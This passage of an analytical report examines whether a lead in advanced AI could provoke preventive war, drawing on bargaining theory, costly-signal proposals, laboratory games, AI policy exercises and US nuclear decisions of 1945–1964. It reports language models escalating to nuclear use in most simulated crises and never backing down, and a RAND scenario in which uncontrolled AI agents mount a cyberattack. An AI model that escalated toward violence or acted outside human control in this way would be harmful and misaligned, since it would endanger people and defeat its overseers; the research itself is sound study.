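Nuclear weapons could also make the shift in power smaller. Fearon noted that the declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting next round rather than giving way, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no reason to attack now. Missiles that could survive a first strike would make such a threat more believable, at least where the state's survival was at stake. If Delaney is right that superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed rival might never reach the desperate position the example assumes.

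### Shifts that rivals cannot see

In these models both sides know how fast the balance of power is shifting, and neither chooses the pace. Debs and Monteiro (2014) object in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment, which a government decides to make. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, they can deter it by threatening to attack before it pays off, so peace depends on the threat of preventive war. If rivals might miss the investment, a government may be tempted to build in secret and present them with the result. Rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence.

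Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival has begun a secret project, and that its spies would miss such a project 80 per cent of the time. If the spies find nothing, the chance that the project exists falls only to 44 per cent. A government prepared to attack at 40 per cent would still attack, and more often than not the rival would have no project.

AI easily creates this kind of uncertainty because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, it cannot be counted as easily as planes or missiles. Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025) that satellite images help analysts estimate a data centre's capacity but don't reveal which algorithms it runs. Governments will know even less about each other's AI if companies keep their best models in-house for longer, although a few well-placed spies could supply much of the missing information.

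Delaney expects more openness to reduce the danger overall, but concedes that a government might be alarmed by what it learned. Britain in 1939 is a precedent. Powell points out that it went to war after its doubts about Hitler's aims had largely cleared, because it had become more confident that it could not satisfy him. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, makes the related point that verifying an AI agreement cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none.

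Carl Shulman was one of the first to study AI as an arms control problem. His *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examined proposals to slow AI by regulation, so that people would have time to make intelligent machines safe. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explained why an agreement to slow AI would be harder to enforce than a nuclear treaty. If a country breaks a nuclear treaty, other states can punish it once they discover the breach, but a country that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might by then be strong enough to withstand any sanctions.

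Shulman and Armstrong also thought cheating would be harder to detect, because AI research needed only skilled people and computers, while nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, specialised equipment. This difference is smaller now that the leading systems depend on enormous data centres, though inspectors would still have to find out what the computers were doing.

They nevertheless saw stronger reasons to agree. Deterrence and alliances limit the danger from one more nuclear power, whereas a single state's AI project could threaten everyone through an accident or military dominance. They suggested that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive strategic advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers might be able to enforce safety rules on later development. Everyone else would then have to trust the enforcers, which brings back the commitment problem.

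### Paying to be believed

Patell and Guest use the theory of costly signals to examine whether the leading state could reassure its rivals before they attacked. Costly signals are actions that make a promise more believable because the state making it gives something up, or would lose something by breaking it.

Two familiar difficulties recur in their analysis. The power-shift problem is that today's penalties may do little to deter a much stronger United States. The type-shift problem is that a government's aims can change. Leaders may start to want dominance once it is within reach, for example. Game theorists usually assume that a player's hidden aims, its "type", stay fixed.

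The model has two possible American governments, one restrained and one aggressive, and the rival cannot tell which it faces. In an example with invented numbers, the rival can attack before the United States gains its decisive advantage, and each side then loses 20 points in the war. If the rival waits, an aggressive government can gain 100 points by threatening the rival's survival, while a restrained government would gain nothing by doing so.

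Political scientists distinguish four kinds of costly signal, according to when the cost falls and whether good behaviour can avoid it.

*Tying hands* means creating a penalty that the government suffers only if it breaks its word, for example by making a public pledge. To stop an aggressive government from breaking its word, the penalty must be at least 100 points. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be that large, and American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and gained by it. The pledge also doesn't reveal whether the government is aggressive, because an aggressive government would make the same pledge to avoid being attacked.

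Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could make a first strike harder to launch by insisting on a say beforehand, but any such requirement would need careful wording. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation by members of the armed forces that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A rapid strike by AI-designed weapons might not meet that definition.

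*Sunk costs* are paid immediately and never recovered. A restrained government would pay up to 20 points to avoid a war. An aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also get the chance to win 100. The aggressive government can match any payment a restrained one would make, so the rival cannot tell from the payment which kind of government it faces.

*Instalment costs*, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fall due later whatever the government does. They fail for the same reason. An aggressive government would pay them for the chance to dominate.

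*Reducible costs* are paid at the start, but the government can recover them by behaving well. Patell and Guest consider these among the more promising signals because they don't rely on angry voters or on foreign governments that still have influence. The United States might place assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its promise. In the example, the deposit would have to be worth at least 100 points.

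Escrow also has practical difficulties. If the deposit were returned on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until the day after to break its promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping a large number of AI chips in a country the United States does not control. Americans could use the chips remotely as long as the United States kept its promise, and the host could seize or destroy them if it did not. A dominant United States might take the chips back by force, so the host would have to act quickly. Since money might by then matter little to the United States, one speculative idea is to deposit things AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

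A signal can distinguish an aggressive government from a restrained one in one case. If an aggressive government feared leaving its advantage unused even more than it feared war, it might accept an early war rather than bind itself, while a restrained government would make the pledge. The rival would then know which type it faced, but only because the aggressive government had chosen to fight.

### Promises built into machines

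Delaney considers the extreme case of a power shift, in which one state becomes dominant, and doubts that outside pressure could hold that state to its promises. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain this kind of dominance, though a reader who had looked into the question put the chance below 10 per cent. Other countries might not object to superintelligence itself. If its owner could guarantee to share the wealth and leave them independent, Delaney argues, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

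The argument covers promises that depend on outside punishment, so it does not rule out a promise that the owner has made itself unable to break. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. Delaney also sees potential in an AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others, and in better lie detection, which might show whether leaders meant to honour a treaty. Rendall and colleagues also list binding commitments among the possible benefits of advanced AI.

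A guarantee could limit what AI systems can do or what they will do. For example, a developer might remove a system's ability to design novel weapons, or train it to refuse such requests. But developers cannot yet make refusals fully reliable, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can train the refusals away with little computing power. Even a system that did no weapons work could make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons, and it might help build a successor without the same limits. A guarantee that passed unchanged from each system to the next would prevent the successor problem, but it could make later mistakes impossible to correct.

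Rivals would also have to check that the systems they know about have the promised limits and that there are no secret systems without them. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States, including in private companies. Chinese military researchers have regarded the abilities of the AI company Google DeepMind as an extension of American state power, so a promise that covered only the government's own systems might not reassure them.

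Inspection could also reveal how to build the system, which is one reason for the leader to resist it. But losing some of its lead would make the coming shift in power smaller. Fearon noted that a rising state can have an incentive to give away part of its new strength if that prevents an attack, and he compared this to the territorial compensation European powers once gave one another. Sharing AI could therefore reassure a rival when a promise would not, because a rival that has the technology no longer has to rely on the leader's word.

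Limits built into hardware might be harder to remove than trained refusals. Researchers have proposed chips that enforce rules about what an AI system may do, but their designers think the technology could take several more years. Patell and Guest also discuss the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Adversaries would have to be sure that the weapons worked as described, that they made up a large enough share of the arsenal, and that the United States could not fake an attack to trigger them. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only need to detect its own location. Governments already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons, but those locks prevent unauthorised use and do not restrict the government itself.

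Another possibility is a system that automatically disables important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, if it detects an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a somewhat similar rule. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. The danger is that an enemy who could fake evidence of a first strike could use the system to disarm the United States.

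These proposals answer Delaney's objection only if the locks are in place before a state gains the advantage and still work afterwards. A state with superintelligence would be unusually good at defeating locks, including its own. A temporary guarantee might still be worth having because, as Patell and Guest point out, even a limited period of safety would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

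### How much reassurance is enough

In Patell and Guest's model, a rival can have some doubt about America's intentions and still not start a preventive war. It attacks only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is greater than c/V, where c is what it would lose in the war and V is what it would lose by being trampled. If c is 20 and V is 100, the threshold is 20 per cent. If nuclear risk raises c to 80, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, and if war would be worse than being trampled, the rival never attacks.

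The model assumes that an attack would remove the threat. If an attack had an even chance of working, and failure left the threat unchanged, the rival would suffer the full losses of war for half the protection. The limit would then double, from 20 to 40 per cent when c is 20.

Doubts about AI therefore make reassurance easier. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against China. The overall chance is 15 per cent, below the limit of 20 per cent, so the United States need not reassure them further. If they were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the overall chance would be 60 per cent, and American promises would have to cut it by two-thirds to reach the limit.

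Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several modest measures. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes, and keep talking to its rivals. No single step would convince a frightened adversary, and some could backfire. New rules for AI-designed weapons, for instance, might lead rivals to think that such weapons were close.

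Other doubts, such as the suspicion of a hidden project, make war more likely. AI progress could also turn the doubts that discourage war into convictions. If Chinese leaders in the example became 80 per cent sure of each of the first two points, the overall danger would rise to 38 per cent. To bring it back within the limit, the United States would have to lower their estimate of the chance that it would trample China from 60 per cent to about 31 per cent, just as its promises were becoming harder to believe.

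## Experiments with people, policy games and language models

In theory, caring about the future supports cooperation when a cheated player can retaliate, and encourages attack when a single victory brings a lasting advantage. Economists and political scientists have tested both predictions by having students play games for money. Policy analysts have taken officials and experts through imagined AI crises, and researchers have had language models play the leaders of nuclear powers.

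### When a cheated player can retaliate

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, play the prisoner's dilemma with anonymous partners. In half the sessions, the chance that a pair would play another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4. After the early games, in which the students were still learning, they cooperated 9 per cent of the time when there was no second round, 27 per cent when the chance of another round was 1/2, and about 38 per cent when it was 3/4.

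To test whether students cooperate more in longer games simply because they are longer, Dal Bó had other students play games of exactly one, two or four rounds, which matched the average lengths of the games with the die. In the fourth round, students who knew it was the last cooperated 11 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for those who might meet again. The students seem to have anticipated this, because the rates already differed in the first round, at 35 per cent in the fixed-length games and 46 per cent in the games with the die.

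Small changes in the payoffs mattered too. In both versions of the game, a student who defected alone got 100 points and left the partner with 10. In one version, each student got 65 points for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection. In the other, they got 75 and 45. If players never cooperate again after being cheated, cooperation can last only when the chance of another round is at least 0.54 with the lower payoffs, or 0.45 with the higher ones. When that chance was 1/2, cooperation should therefore have been possible only with the higher payoffs. Both students cooperated in 19 per cent of rounds with the higher payoffs, compared with 3 per cent with the lower ones.

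In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave students much more practice, with each student playing between 23 and 77 repeated games. In games where theory ruled out lasting cooperation, students cooperated less with experience, until they rarely cooperated.

Two other experiments that Dal Bó reviews are relevant to states. John Duffy and Jack Ochs raised the chance of another round to 0.9 and saw 55 per cent cooperation when players kept the same partner, against 6 per cent when they changed partners every round. Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette found that students cooperated less when they had less reliable information about their partners' actions. Governments trying to judge a rival's AI programme from satellite pictures would also have unreliable information.

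Still, players often defected even when another round was likely. In Dal Bó's experiment, with a 3/4 chance of another round, both students in a pair cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds, and both defected in nearly half.

### When one victory settles everything

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, used the same UCLA laboratory and the same three probabilities, but let one player eliminate the other. Two students contested a prize of 100 points, and each paid 30 points, which the researchers treated as spending on arms. If both chose to split the prize, each kept 20 points a round for as long as the game lasted. If either chose to flip a coin for it, the conflict destroyed 30 points and the winner took the rest. From then on, the winner collected 100 points a round and paid nothing for arms, while the loser got nothing.

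With no later rounds, splitting was worth 20 points to each student and flipping was worth 5. With a 3/4 chance of another round, splitting was worth 80 and flipping 155. The two were worth the same when that chance was 1/3.

The 72 students behaved much as the theory predicted. They chose to flip 27 per cent of the time when there was no chance of a later round, 63 per cent when the chance was 1/2, and 66 per cent when it was 3/4. Because one student could force a coin flip on both, fewer pairs settled than these choices suggest. The share fell from 51 per cent to 13 and then 8 per cent as the chance of a later round rose. Even when that chance was 3/4, about a third of choices were for the split, although it was worth barely half as much as the flip. McBride and Skaperdas think some students may have been avoiding risk.

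The coin flip did little damage compared with a nuclear war. At a 3/4 chance, splitting would have become the better choice only once the flip destroyed 180 points, nearly twice the prize. The result therefore applies best to rivals who expect a conflict to do limited damage. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on the same design, argues that cooperation is more likely if the destruction grows with the players' arms.

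### When one player is about to grow stronger

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested Fearon's account of preventive war on another 72 students. One student in each pair proposed how to divide a prize. The other could accept the offer or force a lottery for permanent ownership, which cost each of them a fifth of one round's prize. The proposer had a 30 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70 per cent chance in every later round, so the other student's best time to force it was the first round.

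Half the students played with a 0.3 chance of another round, and half with a 0.7 chance. At 0.7, in theory, no offer could prevent a fight, because accepting even the whole first prize would be worth about 1.6 prizes to the responder, and fighting would be worth about 2.1. At 0.3, an offer of 73 per cent of the prize should have been enough.

The students played a full set of opponents twice. The first time, they rejected about the same share of opening offers whether the chance of another round was low or high. The second time, they rejected 51 per cent when it was low and 63 per cent when it was high, but that difference is only weak evidence (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). The effect was much clearer for offers of at least 70 per cent of the prize. The students rejected 35 per cent of these when the chance was low and 61 per cent when it was high. These offers are a better test because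 they should have kept the peace only when the chance was low.

Some of the rejections had nothing to do with preventive war. When the chance of another round was low, proposers offered an average of 63 per cent the second time through, less than the 73 per cent needed, so responders often had good reason to refuse.

The students became more warlike with practice when the chance of another round was highest, at 0.7. They rejected 43 per cent of the generous offers the first time through and 61 per cent the second.

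| Experiment | What a successful attack or betrayal won | Chance of another round | Share of choices that were cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó | A gain in one round | 0, 0.5, 0.75 | 9%, 27%, 38% |
| McBride and Skaperdas | The prize in all later rounds | 0, 0.5, 0.75 | 73%, 37%, 34% |
| Tingley, second time through | The prize in all later rounds | 0.3, 0.7 | 49%, 37% |

The payoffs differ too much to compare percentages across rows, so the direction of change is what matters. A longer future made students more cooperative when a victim could retaliate, and less cooperative when the loser was permanently eliminated.

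The students played for small sums, earning about $17 to $32 on average. Tingley acknowledges that political leaders might behave differently, but sees no clear reason why a longer future would have the opposite effect on them. More importantly, these games left out most of what restrains states. The players were anonymous, so they could not carry a reputation from one game to the next, and they had no trade to lose.

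The students also lacked a decisive strategic advantage. Anyone who chose the coin flip had an even chance of losing everything, and Tingley's responders had a 30 per cent chance of losing if they fought immediately. The students' position was closer to that of a rival deciding whether to act before it is too late. These experiments did not test how people behave when they can safely take everything.

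### Policy games about advanced AI

Policy games offer players more realistic choices, but organisers seldom repeat one often enough to measure how often an outcome occurs. In the board game Intelligence Rising, teams play technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers reported that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". They also said this concern had grown over time. The theory predicts this kind of preventive attack, but "sometimes" is not a measured rate, and players do not suffer the real consequences of war.

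The RAND Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes its "Day After" exercises, in which participants face a crisis that is also a step towards a world transformed by AI. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads them in working out what the crisis means for the United States.

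In one scenario, Robot Insurgency, participants advised the president on how to respond to a huge cyberattack that the American government was struggling to trace. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had no known motive. RAND ran the scenario four times with different participants, and identifying the attacker was a central concern in its report on the exercise, *Infinite Potential*. Governments would also need to identify the attacker if rivals tried to deter an AI project by sabotage. Tit-for-tat retaliation requires knowing who attacked, and a government that blamed an innocent country might start a conflict with it.

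In another scenario, Viral Uplift, the threat was biological. RAND reported that participants' advice depended on several judgements, including where they thought the thresholds for escalation and deterrence might lie. Exercises like these help show what advisers would want to know. They are less useful for predicting a war, because all the participants advise the same president and no opposing team decides how to respond.

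Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door simulation of a crisis between the United States and China, played by real American and Chinese teams. The American team believed it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. In the costly-signalling model, a rival may doubt that a reassuring act is sincere but still recognises it as an attempt at reassurance, which the Chinese team did not.

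### Language models as national leaders

Language models can play the same game many times at little cost. In 2025 Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered several models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and collected nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even against hostile opponents, with disastrous results, while Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly. The models' written explanations referred to the likely length of the game and the opponent's strategy.

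In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) then had three models play rival nuclear superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played each of the others six times and a copy of themselves once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One side had better technology but weaker conventional forces. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

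At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), according to a passage of the paper quoted by Tom's Hardware, a technology site. A King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for threats of nuclear strikes. There were only three all-out strategic strikes, all in games with a deadline, and two of them came from the accident rule.

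The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but Payne reports that none ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. When both sides had a record of doing what they said, the conflict sped up. This casts some doubt on the idea that reputation restrains rivals, because a reputation for keeping one's word makes threats as well as promises more believable.

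The models behaved very differently when games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 was passive in the open-ended games and lost them all, but with a deadline it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons and won 75 per cent of games. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game against the other models but only 33 per cent of those with a deadline. These percentages come from only a few games, but the change in GPT-5.2 fits the theory that players cooperate less when they know when the game will end.

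Critics disagree about why the models were so aggressive. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the models' training text, which they consider heavily weighted towards coercion and deterrence theory. On this view, the models were repeating what strategists have written about crises, and the results are weak evidence of what governments would do.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the rules of the game lead AI players to escalate. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, although they did stage nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players started using nuclear weapons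 only when Red received an explicit instruction to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their players could set their own aims and also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, and either freedom could explain the difference. Payne's scoring may also have contributed, because all 21 games had a winner, decided on points if there was no knockout. Axelrod warned that players who care only about finishing ahead have no reason to cooperate.

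Other simulations ended less decisively. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes model runs in which stalemate was the most common result and any nuclear strikes were usually limited. Nuclear use was most likely when the stakes were "critical but not existential". The RUSI analyst reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises.

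Another objection is that no government would let a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that American law calls for a human in the loop, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. This is a good answer to alarming headlines about models choosing nuclear war, but models could still help to explain how crises escalate if they reasoned roughly as people do. The evidence on that is discouraging. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which models facing a crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

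### Where the results agree and clash

With all three methods, some players turned aggressive because waiting looked likely to leave them worse off. Tingley's students fought before their odds fell, governments in Intelligence Rising attacked the leader, and GPT-5.2 escalated as its deadline approached. This supports the fear that rivals would act before anyone had a decisive advantage. But the support is weaker than three independent findings would provide, because language models learn from the literature on deterrence, and policy-game players may well have read it too. This problem affects the student experiment least, since nobody told the students they were playing at war.

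The results differ on whether players compromise. Many students accepted a peaceful division even when fighting would have given them more on average, and League and Dawson's AI players found ways out of two crises, but Payne's AI players never gave way. The rate of nuclear use in his experiment is a poor guide to how often real leaders would escalate, given the doubts about its set-up and the comparison with human experts.

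They also differ on whether military strength leads to aggression by itself. In League and Dawson's game, new weapons did not make Red attack, but a new goal did. The students needed no new goal, because the money already gave them a reason to want the whole prize. If governments resemble League and Dawson's players, a rival has more to fear from the leading state's aims than from its capabilities. The leader's weapons are still a threat, though, because its aims could change far faster than the rival could catch up.

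## The American nuclear advantage, 1945–1964

In the experiments, players who attacked risked at most a few dollars. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and it stayed far ahead for more than a decade afterward. American leaders expected the lead to shrink, so they had the motive for preventive war that Fearon and Powell describe. Yet they never attacked the Soviet Union, and in 1964 they let China become a nuclear power. How much this tells us about a state with a decisive strategic advantage depends on how close the United States came to having one.

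### What the monopoly could do

The United States had very few nuclear bombs at first. The early figures below come from the U.S. government's declassified count, and the Soviet figures after 1949 are estimates.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 2 bombs | None |
| End of 1946 | 9 bombs | None |
| End of 1947 | 13 bombs | None |
| End of 1948 | 50 bombs | None |
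| June 1950 | Nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them | A handful of bombs, which could reach America only on one-way flights or hidden in ships |
| September 1961 | 3,423 weapons on 2,258 aircraft and missiles in the main war plan | About 400 medium bombers, fewer heavy bombers and perhaps 52 intercontinental missiles |

Only the largest bombers could carry the first atomic bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*. These bombers needed foreign bases. The first American plan for war with the Soviet Union relied on airfields in Britain, Egypt and India (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*).

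In 1949 a committee working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, studied what atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would achieve. It expected the attacks to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but thought they might strengthen the Soviet public's will to fight. The historian David Holloway adds that the Chiefs' next emergency war plan assumed that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union.

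Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Time's *Background For War* argued in 1950 that if the Soviet leaders lost their own industrial cities, they could move into the capitals of Western Europe. The United States would then have to bomb those capitals, invade the continent or leave it under Soviet control.

The American nuclear monopoly was not a decisive advantage because the Soviet Union, though it could not strike back at American cities, could retaliate against America's allies.

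The United States probably came closer to a decisive advantage in the early 1950s than it had during its nuclear monopoly. MacKenzie, in *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion*, describes a March 1954 briefing at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force. The command's preferred plan called for 735 bombers to cross the Soviet warning line at the same moment and destroy airfields and cities together. The Soviet Union still had few weapons that could reach the United States. If the United States was ever strongly tempted to use a temporary lead, it should have been then.

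### The argument for striking first

History News Network's *The Immorality of Preventive War* says that respectable opinion during the Cold War dismissed advocates of preventive war as cranks. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars believe, according to a roundtable on his work published by the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF. Gentile's evidence from the late 1940s supports Trachtenberg, because some advocates were senior officers writing to the president.

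In December 1947 a board of scientists and officers reported on the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The board concluded that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence against a surprise atomic attack, and that the United States should revise its definition of aggression. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to President Truman with those paragraphs marked. They called the change a political decision for him but did not argue against it. In a covering letter, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal wrote of a duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack, using the word to include a first strike.

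Advocates of preventive war who went public had less success. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended it in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him. That August the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The policy did not change. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace, though Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s, when war plans were about how to win a war.

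The government considered preventive war more formally in NSC-68, a strategy paper that Paul Nitze and his State Department team finished in April 1950. They rejected the idea because they did not expect atomic bombing alone to make Moscow surrender and thought Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. They also wrote that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

Trachtenberg's *Making Grand Strategy* (1999) shows that NSC-68 aimed to force the Soviet Union back through "calculated and gradual coercion". The hope was to build a military lead large enough to do this without firing a shot. The rearmament that began in late 1950 took two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman's administration was about to leave office.

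Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded Truman in January 1953, inherited the lead that Nitze had wanted. In a note to his Secretary of State that September, he wondered whether an endless and ruinous arms race might oblige the United States to use that lead and start a war at the best moment. But the strategy he approved the next month dropped the aim of eliminating Soviet power, and a policy paper of late 1954 expressly rejected preventive war. Trachtenberg dates the American choice of an essentially defensive strategy to the end of that year. Nitze had already complained that the country was becoming a hedgehog, unattractive to attack but not very worrying to anyone at a distance.

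Eisenhower seems to have thought that even a certain victory over the Soviet Union would not be worth having, an objection that had little to do with Soviet retaliation. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, without a government and starving. AI might weaken this objection by letting a state disarm a rival without wrecking it.

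### The Berlin study of 1961

In June 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the West until December to accept a new status for West Berlin, a Western outpost deep inside East Germany. American contingency plans began with a ground force pushing through to the city. If Soviet troops defeated it, the next step was SIOP-62, the single American plan for nuclear war.

SIOP-62, the American nuclear war plan, called for attacking Soviet and Chinese military bases and cities together. The full force would have killed an estimated 54 per cent of the Soviet population, counting only deaths in the first three days. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) puts deaths in China at 104 million, even though China might have had no part in the war.

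In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, looked for a smaller attack. He counted 88 points the United States would have to hit to remove most of the nuclear threat to its own territory: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 bases where the bombers would refuel on the way to America, and 16 points at missile sites.

The refuelling bases could be bombed an hour later, so the first wave had 62 aim points. Twenty-one of these were close enough to another for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. Kaysen allowed for losing a quarter of the aircraft on the way, which raised the number to 55. They would fly in low, spread out to avoid the radar, and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes of one another. He estimated that the raid would kill between 500,000 and a million Soviet citizens.

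Kaysen saw "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success", but gave no figure. He assumed that Soviet air defences would shoot down none of the bombers. He also warned that there might be more missile sites than he had counted, that some Soviet bombers might already be in the air, and that missile submarines might be at sea. The number of Soviet weapons that reached America could range from zero to nearly the full force.

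By his figures, an American strike could almost succeed and still leave millions of Americans dead. A few megatons landing on cities would kill between 5 and 13 million, because New York and Chicago held so many people. One estimate put the whole Soviet force at 1,644 megatons, so a strike that destroyed 99 per cent of it would leave about 16, more than enough to kill that many. Even if the strike had a 90 per cent chance of stopping every weapon, and failure let through only a few megatons, the expected toll would be 500,000 to 1.3 million Americans.

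Kennedy knew of the study and asked his commanders whether such a strike was feasible. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001) shows that on 20 September General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, advised striking first if general atomic war was inevitable and the United States had located the key Soviet weapons. The record shows no reply from Kennedy, but he did ask how quickly the Soviet Union could launch its missiles. A report a week later put the time at 5 to 10 minutes for fuelled missiles with alert crews and up to three hours for missiles on routine standby. A raid spread over 15 minutes could therefore have succeeded against missiles on routine standby but failed against missiles on alert, and Soviet forces might well have been on alert after fighting had broken out over Berlin.

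General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the existing plan in October and in effect turned Kaysen's down. The crisis eased, and neither plan was tested.

### China's bomb

The United States had a far greater lead over China, which had no nuclear weapons before October 1964 and no means of attacking American cities. John F. Kennedy told his advisers in early 1963 that a nuclear China would be "intolerable". Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) uses declassified records to show what Kennedy's government considered doing about it.

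According to the records, the Kennedy administration did more than talk about stopping China's nuclear programme, although McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed the discussions as talk. The Joint Chiefs listed blockade, sabotage, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear strike among the possible ways to coerce China. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev would not discuss it, and remarked that a nuclear China would be more restrained. In September the CIA and Taiwan agreed to study commando raids on the programme's sites. Kennedy doubted that 300 to 500 men could fly that far without being shot down, and he did not want a repeat of the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba.

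In 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, changed the debate by arguing that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China's forces but China could not destroy America's. In Fearon's model, Kennedy feared a large shift in power, while Johnson expected one too small to justify preventive war. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that Johnson had underestimated the bomb, since losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China.

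In April 1964 Johnson compared four ways of attacking China's nuclear programme. American bombers would need many flights to destroy the sites, Taiwan's air force was too weak, and there were no suitable agents inside China. A team of 100 saboteurs could seriously damage a site but not destroy it. He thought that even a successful attack would delay the programme by only four or five years, after which China might have rebuilt underground. The United States also might not know where all the important sites were.

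That last worry soon proved right. American analysts thought China would make its first bomb from plutonium, so they watched a suspected reactor at Baotou. In late August 1964 they predicted that China would not test a bomb before 1965. But a plant at Lanzhou had been producing highly enriched uranium since January, and China used it in the test of 16 October. A raid on Baotou alone, the simplest sabotage option, would have missed the source of the bomb's uranium.

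On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they preferred a Chinese nuclear test to "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson agreed. They left open the option of an attack if war broke out for another reason, or if the Soviet Union would join in. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest in joining one.

### Why the United States held back

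During its nuclear monopoly, the United States refrained from war with the Soviet Union mostly because the Joint Chiefs did not think their bombs could defeat it. That restraint does not need a moral explanation. By 1961 the obstacle was uncertainty, because a raid might have worked but no one could assure the president that it would.

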